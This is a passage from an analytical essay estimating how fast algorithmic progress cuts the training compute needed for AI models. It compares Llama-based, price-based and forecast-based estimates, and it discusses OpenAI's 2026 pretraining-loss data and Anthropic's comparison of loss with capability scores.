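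Scher is right about the count, at least for k. Twelve Llama models determine k, while the ten buckets contain between 6 and 12 models each. But the number of models is a poor guide to precision. Two Llamas from the same family make a cleaner comparison than two models from different companies, whose data, staff and aims all differ. The Llama estimates therefore vary less. The three families give 4×, 5× and 20× a year, while the buckets range from 2× to 400×. The standard deviation is about 0.4 OOMs per year for the families and 0.8 for the buckets.

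The comparison makes the Llama method look somewhat better than it is, because all three of its results use the same capability trend and the same growth in compute, so an error in either would shift them together. Shah's objection to the scatter of the lines also holds up, because pointing to a smaller dataset elsewhere doesn't reduce the scatter.

### Fixed budgets, an old model and falling prices

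The gains at fixed compute, a median of about 0.4 capability units a year, can be used to test the Llama estimate. With a k of 0.168, compute growth of 4.1× a year adds 0.24 units. That leaves 0.31 of the frontier's 0.55 units a year for better software, compared with the 0.4 measured directly. Converted to compute, these are about 6× and 11× a year, but the gap of 0.09 units is smaller than the uncertainty in the frontier trend. The two results are therefore compatible, though they share a dataset.

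Ho's comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 gives 2× to 5× a year. Over five years, that compounds to a compute saving of 32× to about 3,000×, whereas 10× a year would give 100,000×. The lower rate may reflect slower progress before 2023. It may also be an underestimate, because Ho used the GPT series to convert the improvement into compute, and that series' gains may have come partly from better algorithms and data.

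Prices offer a check that doesn't require estimating training compute. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Much of this fall comes from lower profit margins and cheaper chips rather than better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, tries to remove both effects. It looks only at open models, which any hosting company can offer, so competition keeps prices near cost. It then divides by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a decline of about 3× a year.

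This 3× is a rate for running models and doesn't translate directly into a rate for training them. The compute needed to run a model depends on its parameters, while the compute needed to train it depends on parameters times tokens. If developers shrink parameters and tokens in the same proportion, a model that takes 3 times less compute to run takes 9 times less to train. If they keep the number of tokens the same, training compute also falls by a factor of 3. If they train the smaller model on more tokens, as Alibaba did with Qwen3, training compute falls by less than the compute needed to run the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs about 22 times fewer operations per token than Qwen2.5-72B but took only 11 times less compute to train. The price data are therefore consistent with training rates from under 3× to about 9× a year.

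### The forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah both forecast how little training compute a model would need to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

| | Training compute forecast | Implied annual factor | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 20× | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
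| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 13× | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Progress at 3× a year, for comparison | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3× | – |

Scher's interval here is converted from the general 80% range of 2× to 200× a year. Both forecasts were hard to meet. A model with 3 billion active parameters would reach the amount of compute Scher forecast after training on about 10.6 trillion tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 3.3 billion, had used four times that much compute and still scored below 65.

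The deadline has passed, but nobody can score the forecasts as written, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the index and 65 no longer marks the same level. When making the forecast, Shah assumed that the index would behave regularly over the year, and it didn't. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on a newer version of the index could serve as a rough substitute for the threshold, but that would test a different mix of skills and still require reliable compute estimates for the small models of 2026. Running the ten old benchmarks on those models would be closer to the original question.

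A clean result wouldn't have shown which forecaster was right, because their central forecasts differ by only a factor of 1.6, and even Epoch AI's best-graded compute estimates can be off by a factor of 3. It could still have counted against a rate of 3× a year, which lies outside Shah's interval. Shah also expected the result to overstate real catch-up progress, so the two forecasters disagreed by more than the gap between their forecasts.

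### Pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a kind of data that developers rarely share. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on internal code that it had kept out of training.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight segments with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. METR has since widened its estimate of this factor to between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

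Algorithmic progress did not necessarily become seven times faster, because some of the fall must come from larger training runs. The lines method estimates how much compute is needed to reach a fixed loss, and OpenAI published no compute figures. Loss also falls along a curve towards an unknown floor, and OpenAI notes that as models approach it, smaller gains in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

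The floor matters a great deal. Suppose that loss above the floor shrinks with effective compute as it did for the small Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained, with an exponent of 0.093. Those models learned from web text, so the exponent for OpenAI's code may differ. The yearly growth in effective compute would then be as follows, taking 0.90 as the loss at the break:

| Assumed floor | Before the break | After the break |
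|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3× | 8× |
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 25× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 200× |
| 0.6 | 2.1× | 2,700× |

Each number combines growth in actual compute with algorithmic progress, so isolating algorithmic progress requires dividing by the growth in compute. The data don't yield a rate without the compute and the floor, but they do suggest that effective compute for OpenAI's base models grew slowly until early 2026 and then much faster.

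OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. Using public information, gw (2026) gives a similar account in *gw's Shortform*, saying that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years and then released the gains from two years of research at once in a model known as Spud, from around March 2026. If so, the slow segment understates the underlying progress and the fast one overstates it. The same thing can happen on a line of efficiency records when a developer holds improvements back for one large release.

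There are also doubts about the measurements. The blogger thezvi mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are, and the published figures may not correct for this. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base avoids the tokenizer problem because it was tested on OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's tokenizer. It scored 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the two models have nearly the same loss, a line could be drawn between them if the companies also published their training compute.

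### Capability at a fixed loss

The loss data do help to explain why pre-training estimates and capability lines disagree. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, and stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the comparison that Kaplan drew between loss and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

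| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost equal losses and capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. A method based on loss, like that of the 2024 study, would find almost no progress across either series, while a capability line would show a lot, provided that the extra post-training took little compute. The 3× and 16× estimates can therefore both be roughly correct for what they measure.

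Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶. Newer and more capable models therefore needed less than a quarter of Grok 3's compute one to two years later. This comparison gives only a lower limit on the saving, and Grok 3 probably used compute inefficiently, but it doesn't rely on an outside estimate of Claude's training compute.

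It is harder to say whether progress has sped up since the lines were drawn. METR found no break in the Epoch Capabilities Index to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays the same. However, 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR did find a change inside Anthropic, where test scores, including those of three unreleased models, began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025. METR puts the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times and ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number.

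A doubling like that would far more than double the estimated rate. If the frontier rose by 1.1 units a year instead of 0.55, with k and the growth of compute unchanged, the formula for the Llama estimate would give about 170× a year instead of 6×. At 1.3 times the old pace, it would give 17×. Nobody has checked whether k still holds for models with so much more reinforcement learning, so these figures shouldn't be used as forecasts. But a rate fitted to models from 2023 to 2025 may already be too low for the most advanced developers.
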